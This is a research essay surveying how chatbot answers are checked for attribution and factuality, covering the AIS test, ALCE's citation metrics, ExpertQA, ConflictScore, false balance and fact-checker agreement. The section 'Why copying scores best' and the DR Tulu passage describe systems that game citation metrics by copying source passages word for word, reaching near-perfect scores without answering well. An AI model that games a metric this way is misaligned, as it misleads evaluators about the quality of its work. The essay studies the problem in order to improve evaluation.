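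Let s be a standalone proposition, t the time, and P the part of some body of texts that the system gives as its source, such as a paragraph of Wikipedia. Then s is attributable to P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence:

"According to P, s" (with s interpreted at time t)

Most sentences in a conversation do not stand alone. In the main example, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album, and the system answers that it was "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was at the time, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". To judge this reply, one first has to find its explicature, a linguists' term for a paraphrase that means the same thing without the surrounding conversation. Here the explicature is the long sentence about Harrison and his album. A sentence in a conversation is attributable if it meets four conditions:

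1. The system supplies a source P along with the sentence.
2. The sentence is interpretable in its context. If the system had answered the question about Harrison's age with "it was 25", it would have failed here.
3. The explicature is a standalone proposition. This excludes questions.
4. A generic hearer would affirm "According to P" followed by the explicature.

The source for Harrison's age is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his debut solo album as November 1968, but doesn't mention his age. The hearer has to subtract 1943 from 1968 and notice that his birthday falls before November, so he had already turned 25. To work out that "his" album is Harrison's, the hearer also needs some background knowledge, such as that George is usually a man's name and that musicians release albums.

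Other claims depend on knowledge or assumptions that the source doesn't supply. Suppose a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a system concludes that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the source supports the claim only for a hearer who knows that these three films make up the trilogy and assumes that all three figures refer to the cinema versions. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators, unlike the generic hearer, differ in culture and expertise, which can affect their judgments.

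Their annotators worked in two stages. They first read the system's answer and any earlier conversation without seeing the source, which they might have used to fill gaps in the answer, and decided whether they could interpret the whole answer. If they could, they then saw the source and decided whether it supported every detail in the answer. Five trained annotators judged each answer, with moderate to high agreement, and the majority judgment was final.

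The results can look odd to someone who expects them to measure overall quality. One answer correctly said that "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from the 1945 musical *Carousel*, but it failed because the document named the musical without giving the year. Another answer listed bands when the user had asked in what era the British Invasion in music took place, and it passed because the document supported the list.

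Rashkin and colleagues tested the method on T5, a language model that is tiny by current standards. They fine-tuned two sizes of the model to answer questions in conversation and gave them a document containing the answer. Annotators found that the document supported 87–88% of the answers they could interpret, compared with 22–25% for versions that never saw the document. Annotators could interpret fewer than 60% of the answers from those versions, so only about 13–15% of all those answers passed both stages. The scores are out of date, but the large gap is what one would expect if the test measures reliance on the document. They don't measure how well a model finds sources, because the researchers had chosen the right document in advance.

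### Why copying scores best

Annotators in the same study judged summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. A program that builds summaries from sentences in the article scored 99.4%, and one that writes its own sentences scored 87.2%. Summaries written by the news sites' own journalists scored only 54.1%.

The journalists may still have been right. Their summaries were bullet points published with the articles, and Rashkin and colleagues suspect that some relied on a headline, a picture or what readers already knew. One described the football club Blackpool as bottom of its league. This was not in the article, but regular readers of the sports pages may well have known it.

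Optimising a system for attribution alone would therefore tend to produce one that copies. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) checked its benchmark, ALCE, with a system designed to do this. The system answered each question by repeating the first passage the search returned and citing it. It scored 99.4% on both of ALCE's citation measures, while ChatGPT scored below 75%. But the copied passages made long, unnatural answers, which scored 20.8 for fluency, compared with 66.6 for ChatGPT's.

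Copying only the first two sentences of the passage fixed the fluency and still scored 98.7% for citations. But this version scored only 18.9% on ALCE's measure of correctness, the share of expected short answers that appear in the response, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. So even with attribution, an answer key is still needed, at least during development, to judge whether the supported text answers the question.

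Developers of newer systems have to guard against the same shortcut. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write long research reports with citations, using reinforcement learning with a reward for good citations. During training, a second language model compared sample reports and wrote new marking criteria, some of which penalized bad habits. Shao and colleagues give the example of copying sources word for word to increase citation precision.

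### Citation recall and citation precision

A long answer can have many sentences and several citations for each, so a single verdict of "supported" or "not supported" gives little detail. One of the two measures Gao and colleagues use is citation recall, the share of sentences that their citations fully support. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages together support all of it, and 0 otherwise.

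Citation precision is the share of citations that are useful. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if both of these hold:

- The cited passage does not support the sentence by itself.
- The sentence's other citations still support it when one removes this citation.

Suppose a chatbot writes three sentences about the University of Warsaw and cites four sources. The history page gives 1816 as the year of the founding decree, and the campus map has no dates. Page A says only that the university opened in 1818, and page B says only that the law school dates from 1808.

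| Sentence | Citations | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander I founded the university in 1816. | history page, campus map | 1 | history page 1, campus map 0 |
| It opened in 1818, ten years after the law school. | page A, page B | 1 | page A 1, page B 1 |
| It reopened in 1915 with teaching in Polish. | campus map | 0 | campus map 0 |

Two of the three sentences have full support, so citation recall is 67%. Three of the five citations are useful, so citation precision is 60%. The third sentence is true, but that doesn't raise its score. If the chatbot had written that the university was founded in 1915 and cited the mistaken travel guide, the sentence and its citation would both have scored 1. Gao and colleagues write that citation recall "entails a well-supported and truthful answer", but it can guarantee truth only if the cited passages are true.

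The precision measure also has a flaw, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the chatbot adds page C to the second sentence, and page C also gives only the university's opening date, 1818. Removing either page A or page C would then leave the sentence supported, so both count as irrelevant. Only two of the six citations now count as useful, and precision falls from 60% to 33% because the chatbot cited a second page that confirms the date. A human reader would give credit for partial support, but no program available in 2023 could reliably recognise it.

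ALCE uses a language model as its verifier, which agreed with human judgments 85% of the time on recall and 78% on precision. Selecting answers by the verifier's scores can favor answers that it mistakenly scores too high. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one the verifier scored highest on recall. On one set of questions, this raised recall from 75.3% to 83.9% as measured by the verifier, but only from 74.7% to 79.3% as measured by humans.

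### Ways to produce attributed text

The simplest method is to ask a model to name its sources from memory, and it works badly. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which only 14% of the references that ChatGPT suggested existed. Most researchers therefore give the model access to outside documents. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and sorted the methods that use outside documents by when the documents come in:

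- Retrieve, then write (58%). The system searches first and gives the model the results to write from.
- Write, then find sources (18%). The model answers from memory, and the system then looks for pages that support each claim.
- Write from documents that the user supplies (20%), as in summarisation.
- Search while writing (4%). The model decides when it needs more evidence.

Some systems write an answer first and then revise it. Li and colleagues describe RARR, a 2023 method that takes the output of any model, searches for evidence and edits whatever the evidence does not support, while keeping as much of the original as possible. If RARR checked the 1915 date against the university's history page, it should change the year and leave the rest of the sentence alone. If the search found only the travel guide, RARR could change a correct 1816 to 1915.

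On the everyday "why" and "how" questions in ALCE, ChatGPT gave better citations but less correct answers when it wrote from retrieved passages than when it wrote from memory. Its citation recall was 51% when it wrote from five retrieved passages, and 15.5% when it wrote from memory and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. But the answers from memory contained 18.6% of the expected points, compared with 12.0% for the answers from passages. Gao and colleagues read the outputs and found that irrelevant passages easily distracted the model, and that its answers from memory were often correct but unlike any passage the search had returned.

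Later results suggest that the problem is writing without sources rather than adding citations late. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) removed the citations that Llama-3.1-70B had included when writing ALCE answers and had a much smaller model add new ones. The new citations had lower recall (54.8% vs. 61.4%) but higher precision (65.9% vs. 58.1%), so they were about as good overall.

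In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing during writing with citing afterwards on four datasets, mostly with a small Llama model. They recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses because it covered more of the expected sources. On ALCE's questions, the most advanced method that cites afterwards covered 75% of the expected sources, compared with 37% for its counterpart that cites while writing. However, the two methods differ in more than timing. Some of the figures are also puzzling. On a set of fact-checking claims, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but only 27% for coverage, although the paper defines both measures by how many of the expected citations appear. The finding that retrieval matters most is easier to accept. On the same claims, adding a search step raised the correctness of citing while writing from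 27% to 77%.

Most systems of 2025 and 2026 search before they write, but they differ in when they add citations. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes the Research feature of its chatbot, Claude. A lead agent plans the work, sends other agents to search in parallel, combines their findings and decides whether to search again. When the report is finished, a separate "CitationAgent" goes through it and the documents to decide where citations belong. DR Tulu instead cites as it writes. It cites short snippets, which readers can check more quickly than a whole page, which is all that many commercial systems link to. *C²-Cite* (2026) also trains a model to insert citations as it writes.

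These agents search far more freely than earlier systems. In 2023, ChatGPT's citation recall on one set of ALCE questions fell from 73.6% to 58.3% when it ran its own searches while writing. In 2025, Shao and colleagues were training a model to choose its own searches over many steps.

Anthropic had a language model grade its system's reports on several criteria, including "factual accuracy", citation accuracy and source quality. Anthropic defines factual accuracy as whether claims match sources, which is attribution. It grades source quality separately, as Rashkin and colleagues proposed.

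### Experts judge answers in their own fields

In practice as well as in theory, a source can support a false claim or fail to support a true one. *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) recruited 484 people with formal education and at least three years' work in one of 32 fields. These experts wrote questions from their professional lives, such as how to stage and treat a particular cancer, and then judged answers to their own questions. The dataset has 2,177 questions. For each sentence of an answer, an expert rated separately whether the cited evidence supported it, whether it was correct, whether the source was reliable and whether it needed a citation at all.

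The answers came from Bing Chat and from GPT-4 in several set-ups. When GPT-4 wrote from retrieved passages, its citations gave complete support more often than in the other GPT-4 set-ups, but 18% of the sentences that needed a citation had none. When a program looked for sources afterwards, every sentence got a citation, but more of the citations gave incomplete support. When GPT-4 cited from memory, it named plausible websites such as nasa.gov, but more than 60% of the time the page's content did not match the claim. Yet experts rated 87–89% of the answers GPT-4 wrote without retrieval as useful, compared with 73–80% of the answers from systems that searched first. This comparison excludes the 23–38% of questions that the retrieval systems declined to answer.

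In many fields, experts rated more than 85% of claims as probably or definitely correct. But about 35% of claims in medicine and 31% in law lacked complete support, so many claims were probably true but badly cited. The correctness ratings are uncertain, because a single expert judged each answer quickly, and experts rated just over half of the claims as definitely correct.

Malaviya and colleagues also ran ALCE's verifier on these claims. The experts agreed with 88% of its judgments that a claim was supported, but it accepted only 38% of the claims that they considered supported. One claim was that baking soda or calcium carbonate raises the pH of water. According to the cited page, alkalis raise pH, and baking soda is an example. The expert knew that calcium carbonate is also an alkali and accepted the claim, but the verifier rejected it. Further training on the experts' labels raised the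 38% to 91% but lowered the 88% to 82%. A general-purpose verifier can thus make well-supported expert answers look unsupported.

### Limits that its supporters accept

Rashkin and colleagues describe checking a claim against a known source as "necessary but not sufficient" for good text. Supporters of attribution also accept that it doesn't apply to some useful text.

Much of the information a model uses comes from its training data, and Li and colleagues say that models cannot yet trace that information to a source. If a model gives the right founding year from memory and cites nothing, the answer fails the AIS test. Schreieder and colleagues found only 25 papers on this kind of attribution, which uses no outside documents, and 72% of those mainly tested how existing models behave.

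Common knowledge raises a different difficulty, since nobody needs a source for the claim that Warsaw is in Poland. Li and colleagues see no clear line between general knowledge and claims that need a citation, and they warn that too many citations can overwhelm readers. Gao and colleagues treat every sentence as needing a citation, because they found that almost every sentence models write is informative. But the experts in ExpertQA judged that 17–22% of claims needed no citation.

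The AIS test also does not apply to questions or commands, and it works poorly for small talk. When Rashkin and colleagues applied it to conversations between people who had Wikipedia passages to draw on, only 16% of the interpretable replies passed. People had added opinions and details from their own lives, such as where their parents came from. These made the conversation livelier, but the passages did not support them.

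The test is harder to apply to original reasoning. It allows some inference, such as the sum that gives Harrison's age, but Rashkin and colleagues leave users to decide how far a system may go beyond its sources. One physicist in ExpertQA asked for a way to observe phenomena outside the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. Sources can support the physics behind a new experiment, but none can contain the claim that an experiment nobody has proposed would work. A system limited to what its sources state could only describe experiments that others had already suggested.

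## The case for reporting disagreement instead of one answer

A chatbot can pass tests of factuality or attribution with a single answer even where good sources disagree. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether fasting is beneficial for people with diabetes. A few small studies found that intermittent fasting helped patients lose weight and reduced their need for insulin, but one web page advises people with diabetes against it. A chatbot could answer "yes" and cite the studies, or "no" and cite the advice, and either answer would pass the "according to" test. A factuality test would have to count one answer as correct or, like SimpleQA, leave the question out.

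Supporters of reporting disagreement argue that any single verdict here, whether "true" or "supported", misstates what is known. The evidence so far is promising, thin and disputed, and a patient deciding whether to fast needs to know all of that. The argument assumes only that competent people who have seen the evidence do not yet agree. The question may still have a true answer, and larger trials may settle it. Abstaining wouldn't help the patient much either, because "I don't know" leaves out the studies and the warning.

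### Disagreement among annotators

This position owes much to research on how people label text. Most datasets record one correct label for each item, often by majority vote. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) call the assumption behind this the myth of "one truth". They had crowd workers read medical sentences and choose the relation between two highlighted terms, such as "treats", "prevents" or "causes". When a sentence described antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus, every worker chose "treats". Another sentence said that when antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War, DDT controlled the insects that spread typhus. Workers were split between "treats" and "prevents", because the sentence only implies what antibiotics do.

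A majority vote would hide this difference between a clear sentence and a vague one, so Aroyo and Welty record how many workers chose each relation. They also warn against removing disagreement with stricter instructions. One set of guidelines required annotators to treat locations as permanent, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky leaving Washington counted as showing that she is located there. Annotators who follow this rule will agree, but that doesn't make their labels better.

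Even the medical experts agreed with each other on only 30% of the sentences. They also tended to mark relations they knew to be true when the sentence did not express them, while the crowd read more literally. Some of the disagreement therefore arose because some people judged whether a relation was true and others judged whether the sentence supported it.

Aroyo and Welty conclude that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and closely related to consensus. Their experiments don't show this, because the workers disagreed about what a sentence expresses. Whether antibiotics cure typhus does not depend on their votes. Aroyo and Welty also did not treat all disagreement as informative, and labelled workers who consistently disagreed with everyone else as low quality.

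Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether such disagreement is noise. They showed each of 500 sentence pairs to 50 people and asked how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. This is close to asking whether a source supports a claim. If people differ only through carelessness, their ratings should cluster around one value, and adding raters should make that value clearer. If they read the sentences in two different ways, the ratings should form two clusters, and new ratings should fall into the same two clusters.

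After removing unreliable raters, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They set aside ten ratings per pair and used the rest to predict them. About 20% of the pairs had a substantial second cluster, and extra clusters tended to improve the predictions. For example, raters were divided over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. Giving people a whole paragraph instead of a sentence increased the disagreement, though longer texts also take more effort to rate. But most pairs had only one cluster, so the study is evidence only against always using a single label.

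Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, distinguishes variation, where several labels may be reasonable, from errors such as slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. A single label makes sense for "What is the capital of Italy?" but often not for "Is this comment toxic?" Some datasets, such as the fact-checking set AmbiFC, now keep every annotator's label. But Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from 2020 to 2025, argue that researchers still treat human disagreement as technical noise when they define ground truth.

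### Scoring a model against a split vote

An answer key can record how people split instead of who won. Suppose 100 annotators compare a claim with a source. Sixty say that the source supports the claim, 30 say that it contradicts the claim, and ten say that it does neither. Two models each give a probability for every label:

| | Supports | Contradicts | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 60% | 30% | 10% |
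| Confident model | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Spread model | 55% | 35% | 10% |

Both models rate "supports" as most likely, so a majority-vote key marks both correct. The Manhattan distance separates them by adding up the differences between the model's probabilities and the annotators' shares:

confident model: |0.98 − 0.60| + |0.01 − 0.30| + |0.01 − 0.10| = 0.76

spread model: |0.55 − 0.60| + |0.35 − 0.30| + |0.10 − 0.10| = 0.10

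A perfect match scores 0, and the worst possible score is 2. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggested another measure, cross-entropy. It multiplies each annotator share by the natural logarithm of the model's probability for that label, adds up the results and reverses the sign. The confident model scores 1.85 and the spread model 0.90, and again lower is better. With this measure, a perfect match scores 0 only when the annotators are unanimous, and on this item it scores 0.90. A model that gave "supports" 100% would get an infinite penalty.

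For such reasons, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues dropped cross-entropy when they ran a competition on predicting annotators' votes (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025). They used the Manhattan distance for unordered labels and the Wasserstein distance for ratings on a scale. When people chose 6, the Wasserstein distance penalizes a prediction of 5 less than a prediction of 1.

In one task, systems predicted how annotators had voted on whether social media replies were ironic. The best system's average Manhattan distance was 0.42, compared with 0.52 for giving every reply the same typical split. With two labels, 0.42 means the predicted shares were off by 21 percentage points on average. Some of that error may come from having only about five annotators per reply. If the wider population splits 60/40, a system that predicts exactly 60/40 will miss the votes of five random people by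 an average of 17 points. Aroyo and Welty needed at least 15 workers per sentence before the split stabilized.

Making models better at finding single answers may also make them worse at predicting human disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared ways of reasoning on three tasks. Models predicted disagreement less well when they used the style of reasoning learned from reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, possibly because this training rewards one right answer.

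A split vote shows how many annotators believe a claim, not how likely the claim is to be true. If 30% of annotators believed the travel guide that dates the University of Warsaw to 1915, that would not mean there is a 30% chance the university was founded that year. To report disagreement about facts, a chatbot has to check the sources as well as the votes.

### ConflictScore

Scores such as FActScore treat all the reference texts as one body. They can count a claim as supported because one document supports it, even if another contradicts it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, a June 2026 paper from the University of Pennsylvania and Microsoft, keep the documents apart:

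1. A language model splits the response into claims.
2. It compares each claim with each document and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. Partial support counts as support.
3. A program calculates two scores from the labels, and lower is better for both.

ConflictScore-Count (CS-C) is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. ConflictScore-Ratio (CS-R) measures how one-sided the evidence is. If s documents support a claim and c contradict it, the claim's ratio is c / (s + c), and CS-R is the average ratio over all claims.

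Suppose a chatbot retrieves ten pages about the University of Warsaw. Nine give 1816 as the founding year, and the tenth, a travel guide, gives 1915. The first two rows of the table show how a response would score if its only claim were one of these dates, and the other rows show different splits.

| Claim | Supporting | Contradicting | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded in 1816 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
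| Founded in 1915 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| An evenly disputed claim | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A claim no page supports | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

CS-C is the same for 1816 and 1915, while CS-R is nine times as high for 1915. Even the claim contradicted by every page gets the best CS-C score, because the pages do not conflict with each other. CS-C should therefore be reported with CS-R or a factuality score.

Including the disagreement among sources in a response can improve its scores. Liu and colleagues asked the chatbot Perplexity whether everyone should get vaccinated, and it said this was strongly recommended. Two of its sources supported the answer, but two contradicted it by listing exceptions, such as people with severe allergies. If the answer had recommended vaccination in general and mentioned the exceptions, all four sources would have supported at least part of it, and both scores would have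 fallen to zero.

To test whether the method finds conflicts, Liu and colleagues combined existing datasets into ConflictBench, which has 2,293 claims with documents. The evidence conflicts for 1,280 of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90% of the conflicts and wrongly reported one in only 2% of the other cases. But on controversial questions from the web, it reported a conflict in 16% of the cases that had none, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 29%. The researchers examined 50 apparent mistakes and found that 28 came from wrong or outdated labels in the original datasets.

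Liu and colleagues then gave three models conflicting documents on 100 controversial topics and asked for three-paragraph reports. Deep research agents do a larger version of this task, and overconfident synthesis is a particular worry with them. One prompt did not mention conflict, another briefly told the model to be cautious and consider all perspectives, and a third gave detailed rules for hedging and attributing claims. The table shows CS-C.

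| Model | No mention of conflict | Brief instruction | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

The instructions barely helped, and the detailed rules made Qwen's score worse. CS-R also changed little, staying between 14% and 19%. The two scores imply that where the evidence conflicted, on average no more than about a third of the relevant documents contradicted the model's claim, so the models' claims mostly agreed with the majority of their documents.

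These results may understate how much the reports changed. If a report says that one source found a benefit and another found none, the program may split this into two claims and count each as one-sided. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is why the detailed rules did not help. A reader would probably call such a report balanced, and supporters of attribution would want reports like it.

Cattan and colleagues found a much larger effect when they judged whole responses. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash in reasoning mode properly handled only 36% of questions with conflicting opinions. It usually failed by giving only one view or strongly favouring one. When it first had to identify why its sources disagreed, it handled 73% properly. The studies used different models and tasks, but the contrast suggests that prompts can change how a response presents a dispute without changing its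 ConflictScore much.

### False balance

The main objection to reporting disagreement is that it can create false balance, the impression that two views are equally well supported when the evidence strongly favours one. ConflictScore encourages this in the Warsaw example. A chatbot that answers only "1816" is right, but has a CS-C of 1. It could add that, according to one travel guide, the university was founded in 1915. That date is wrong, but if the program kept this as one claim, all ten pages would support part of the answer and both scores would be perfect.

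This case is plausible. About half of the conflicts in ConflictBench come from passages that earlier researchers altered or wrote to be false, and one of the questions is when the University of Warsaw was established. Such passages are a fair test of whether a program can detect contradictions, but a poor guide to what a chatbot should tell its users.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all documents equally, so a conspiracy website counts as much as a review of a hundred clinical trials. Counting documents can also favour a common mistake over a correct minority. In another experiment, they told four models about the conflicts in their sources and had them answer TruthfulQA questions again. Accuracy rose for all four, from 84.9% to 89.0% in the best case. But one model changed its correct answer, that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it,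 because several seemingly authoritative pages said that chewing gum was illegal.

Research on journalism suggests that false balance misleads readers even when they have the correct numbers. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, told participants exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Participants who also read comments from one expert on each side were worse than those who saw only the counts at distinguishing issues on which the experts largely agreed from issues on which they were divided.

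False balance can do harm in medicine. In September 2025, the US president publicly linked taking paracetamol during pregnancy to autism. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review of the controversy, criticises news coverage that presented the president's warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid sides. A chatbot summarising that coverage could repeat the false balance while citing its sources accurately.

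Supporters can reply that a good report of disagreement includes its extent. Some journalists already use "weight-of-evidence" reporting, which mentions a minority view but tells readers which view most of the evidence and experts support. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* cites earlier studies in which newspaper articles of this kind reduced the damage from misleading reports. Koehler's results suggest that adding a number to an otherwise balanced article is not enough, so a chatbot may also need to give the minority view less space.

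Another reply is to give reliable sources more weight. Liu and colleagues tried a simple version by having a model judge how trustworthy its documents were before answering again. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 85.03% to 85.19%, or about one more correct answer in 600 questions. Better weights might help more, but someone has to choose them. Ignoring reliability isn't neutral either. The prompt in *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) tells a model that its documents may be lopsided and that it should weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. This could help when someone has flooded the search results with one view, but it is bad advice when the documents are lopsided because the evidence favors one side.

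Cattan and colleagues propose that chatbots report a debate only when there is one. They sort search results into five types and give each its own response:

| Type | Example | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without hedging |
| Compatible answers | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine them |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Summarise the views neutrally |
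| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Prefer the latest figure |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the wrong source |

Under this scheme, the travel guide's 1915 would be misinformation, and the chatbot should simply answer 1816. Recognising the type is difficult, however. Asking Gemini to identify it first helped with conflicting opinions, but proper answers to questions without a conflict fell from 78% to 75%. When the researchers told the model the correct type, it answered properly 88% of the time for conflicting opinions and 90% for no conflict.

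Newer models are only somewhat better at recognising the type of conflict. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (October 2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash identified it correctly for 70% of questions, compared with 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The original dataset had only five cases of misinformation, so they made more by adding one false source to the results for each of 96 questions without a conflict. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 52% of these as misinformation.

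They also tested whether the predicted types led to better answers. With one language model as judge, the predicted types raised the share of proper responses from 88% to 92%, but with another they made no significant difference. The correct types helped according to both judges. Koehler measured what readers came to believe about the state of expert opinion, but neither Khatri and colleagues nor Cattan and colleagues did.

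## How far people disagree about what is true, and why

Factuality tests need people to judge which claims are true, and a chatbot that reports only genuine disputes must distinguish them from mistakes. Fact-checkers, the journalists and organisations that publish verdicts on claims, make these judgments professionally. If they often disagree about the same claim, a single answer key for claims of that kind is hard to defend. Researchers have compared their verdicts several times and have described fairly similar results as both poor and almost perfect agreement.

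### One set of ratings, two readings

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared two American fact-checkers, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker, on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race. PolitiFact uses six ratings, from "True" down to "Pants on Fire". The Post gives false or misleading statements one to four Pinocchios, and true ones a Geppetto Checkmark. Lim collected 1,178 fact-checks from PolitiFact and 325 from the Post, but found only 77 statements that both had checked. By a widely repeated count, the two gave the same rating to 49 of these and a similar rating to another 22, or 92% in total.

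Yet Lim concluded in a 2017 draft that there was "little agreement". The draft's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?*, gives a kappa of 0.52, about the same as for the two language models that checked the cardiology answers. Lim also wrote that 14 of 70 statements received "completely opposite" ratings. News sites reported that even fact-checkers could not agree on what is true.

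The journalism institute Poynter (2017) examined how the draft arrived at the 14. Lim had converted both sets of ratings to a scale from 1 (most accurate) to 5, then split the scale between 3 and 4. This put PolitiFact's "Half True" and the Post's Three Pinocchios on opposite sides, although they are adjacent on the scale. Poynter counted 15 statements whose ratings fell on different sides of the split, seven of them with adjacent ratings. The other eight must have been rated at least two steps apart, so the draft exaggerated a real difference. No statement got a 1 from one fact-checker and a 4 or 5 from the other. The published abstract is milder, reporting fairly good agreement on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, and much less on statements in the range of "Half True" or "Mostly False".

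One-step differences are to be expected, because nobody designed the two scales to match. PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, told Poynter that Two Pinocchios could correspond to "Half True" or to "Mostly False". Many of the journalists in the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *World of trade-offs* also found it hard to fit complicated political claims into any set of ratings. Kappa in its basic form counts a one-step difference as full disagreement, so two raters who are always within one step of each other can still get a low score.

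A larger study reached the opposite conclusion. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, collected 22,349 articles that Snopes and PolitiFact published between January 2016 and August 2022. They used Lim's hand-matched statements to choose a method for finding matching claims automatically, as Lee and colleagues' *Appendix C* (2023) explains. It found 749 claims at Snopes with a match at PolitiFact. The ratings were the same for 521 of them and different for 228. Lee and colleagues then examined the 228 by hand and sorted them by the reason for the difference:

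| Reason | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has finer ratings, such as "Miscaptioned" | 98 |
| The two fact-checkers focused on different things | 59 |
| The claims were similar, but the key information differed | 57 |
| Snopes called the claim unproven, and PolitiFact called it false | 13 |
| The two contradicted each other | 1 |

They conclude that the two fact-checkers really conflicted only once in 749 claims. This overstates the agreement about as much as Lim's draft understated it. The 57 pairs with different key information are matching errors, such as a claim that five people died in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 paired with a claim that only one did. These pairs show neither agreement nor disagreement, and removing them leaves 692 claims.

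Some of the 59 differences in focus also look like mild disagreements. One claim was that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay raise. Both fact-checkers found that salaries had not changed since 2009, but PolitiFact rated the claim "Mostly False" instead of "False" because the budgets for lawmakers' offices had gone up. If one counts all 59, the 13 unproven claims and the one contradiction, the two fact-checkers disagreed on 73 of 692 claims, or about 11%.

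Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, studied Donald Trump's statements during his first term as president. PolitiFact had rated 513 of them "Half True" or worse, and 77% of those also appeared in the Washington Post's database of his false and misleading statements. The two fact-checkers agreed only moderately on how serious the falsehoods were, with a correlation of 0.45 (1 would be perfect), but Markowitz and colleagues report nearly complete agreement on whether statements were true or false.

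That finding partly results from how the data was selected. The Post's database contains only statements it had judged false or misleading, so nearly any statement in both places would count as agreement. A second comparison is more convincing but much smaller. Of 100 PolitiFact statements drawn at random, FactCheck.org had also checked 21 and Snopes had checked eight, and neither disagreed with PolitiFact about whether any of them was true.

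These comparisons cover only claims that two organisations both chose to check. Fact-checkers mostly choose claims they suspect, and in Lee and colleagues' data only 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts were "True" or "Mostly True". With verdicts this lopsided, much of the raw agreement would arise by chance. The kind of claim also affects agreement. Snopes checks many internet rumours, which are often made up, while candidates for president have reason to word their claims so they are hard to refute.

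### Rating whole articles

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, hired three experienced fact-checkers to each research the same 207 news articles, rather than letting them choose what to check. Facebook supplied the articles, favouring those that were widely shared, dealt with civic or health topics, or looked likely to be false.

All three fact-checkers chose the same label (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for 49.3% of the articles. Two of the three agreed on another 42.0%, and all three chose different labels for the remaining 8.7%. Kappa was 0.38, lower than in Lim's draft. The fact-checkers also rated accuracy on numerical scales, and the average correlation between two fact-checkers' ratings was 0.69 for nonpolitical articles and 0.56 for political ones.

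Lower agreement is to be expected here because an article contains many claims, and what one person calls false another may reasonably call misleading. When the researchers discussed a first batch of 20 articles with the fact-checkers, they found reasoned disagreements rather than misunderstandings, so carelessness does not seem to be the main reason.

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, merged "false" and "misleading" into one label. They sent new articles to six fact-checkers from leading national outlets, usually within two or three days of publication, and treated the most common verdict as correct. Conservative commentators have since publicised how often the six disagreed. The Patriot Post (2024), citing the study's supplement, reports unanimous verdicts on 44.62% of 265 articles, with four to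 six fact-checkers per article, and The Washington Stand reports a kappa of 0.42. Six people are less likely to be unanimous than three, so this is no worse than Allen and colleagues' result. Still, the fact-checkers did not agree closely, even with a single label for everything false or misleading. Such new articles may be harder to judge because few other sources have covered them.

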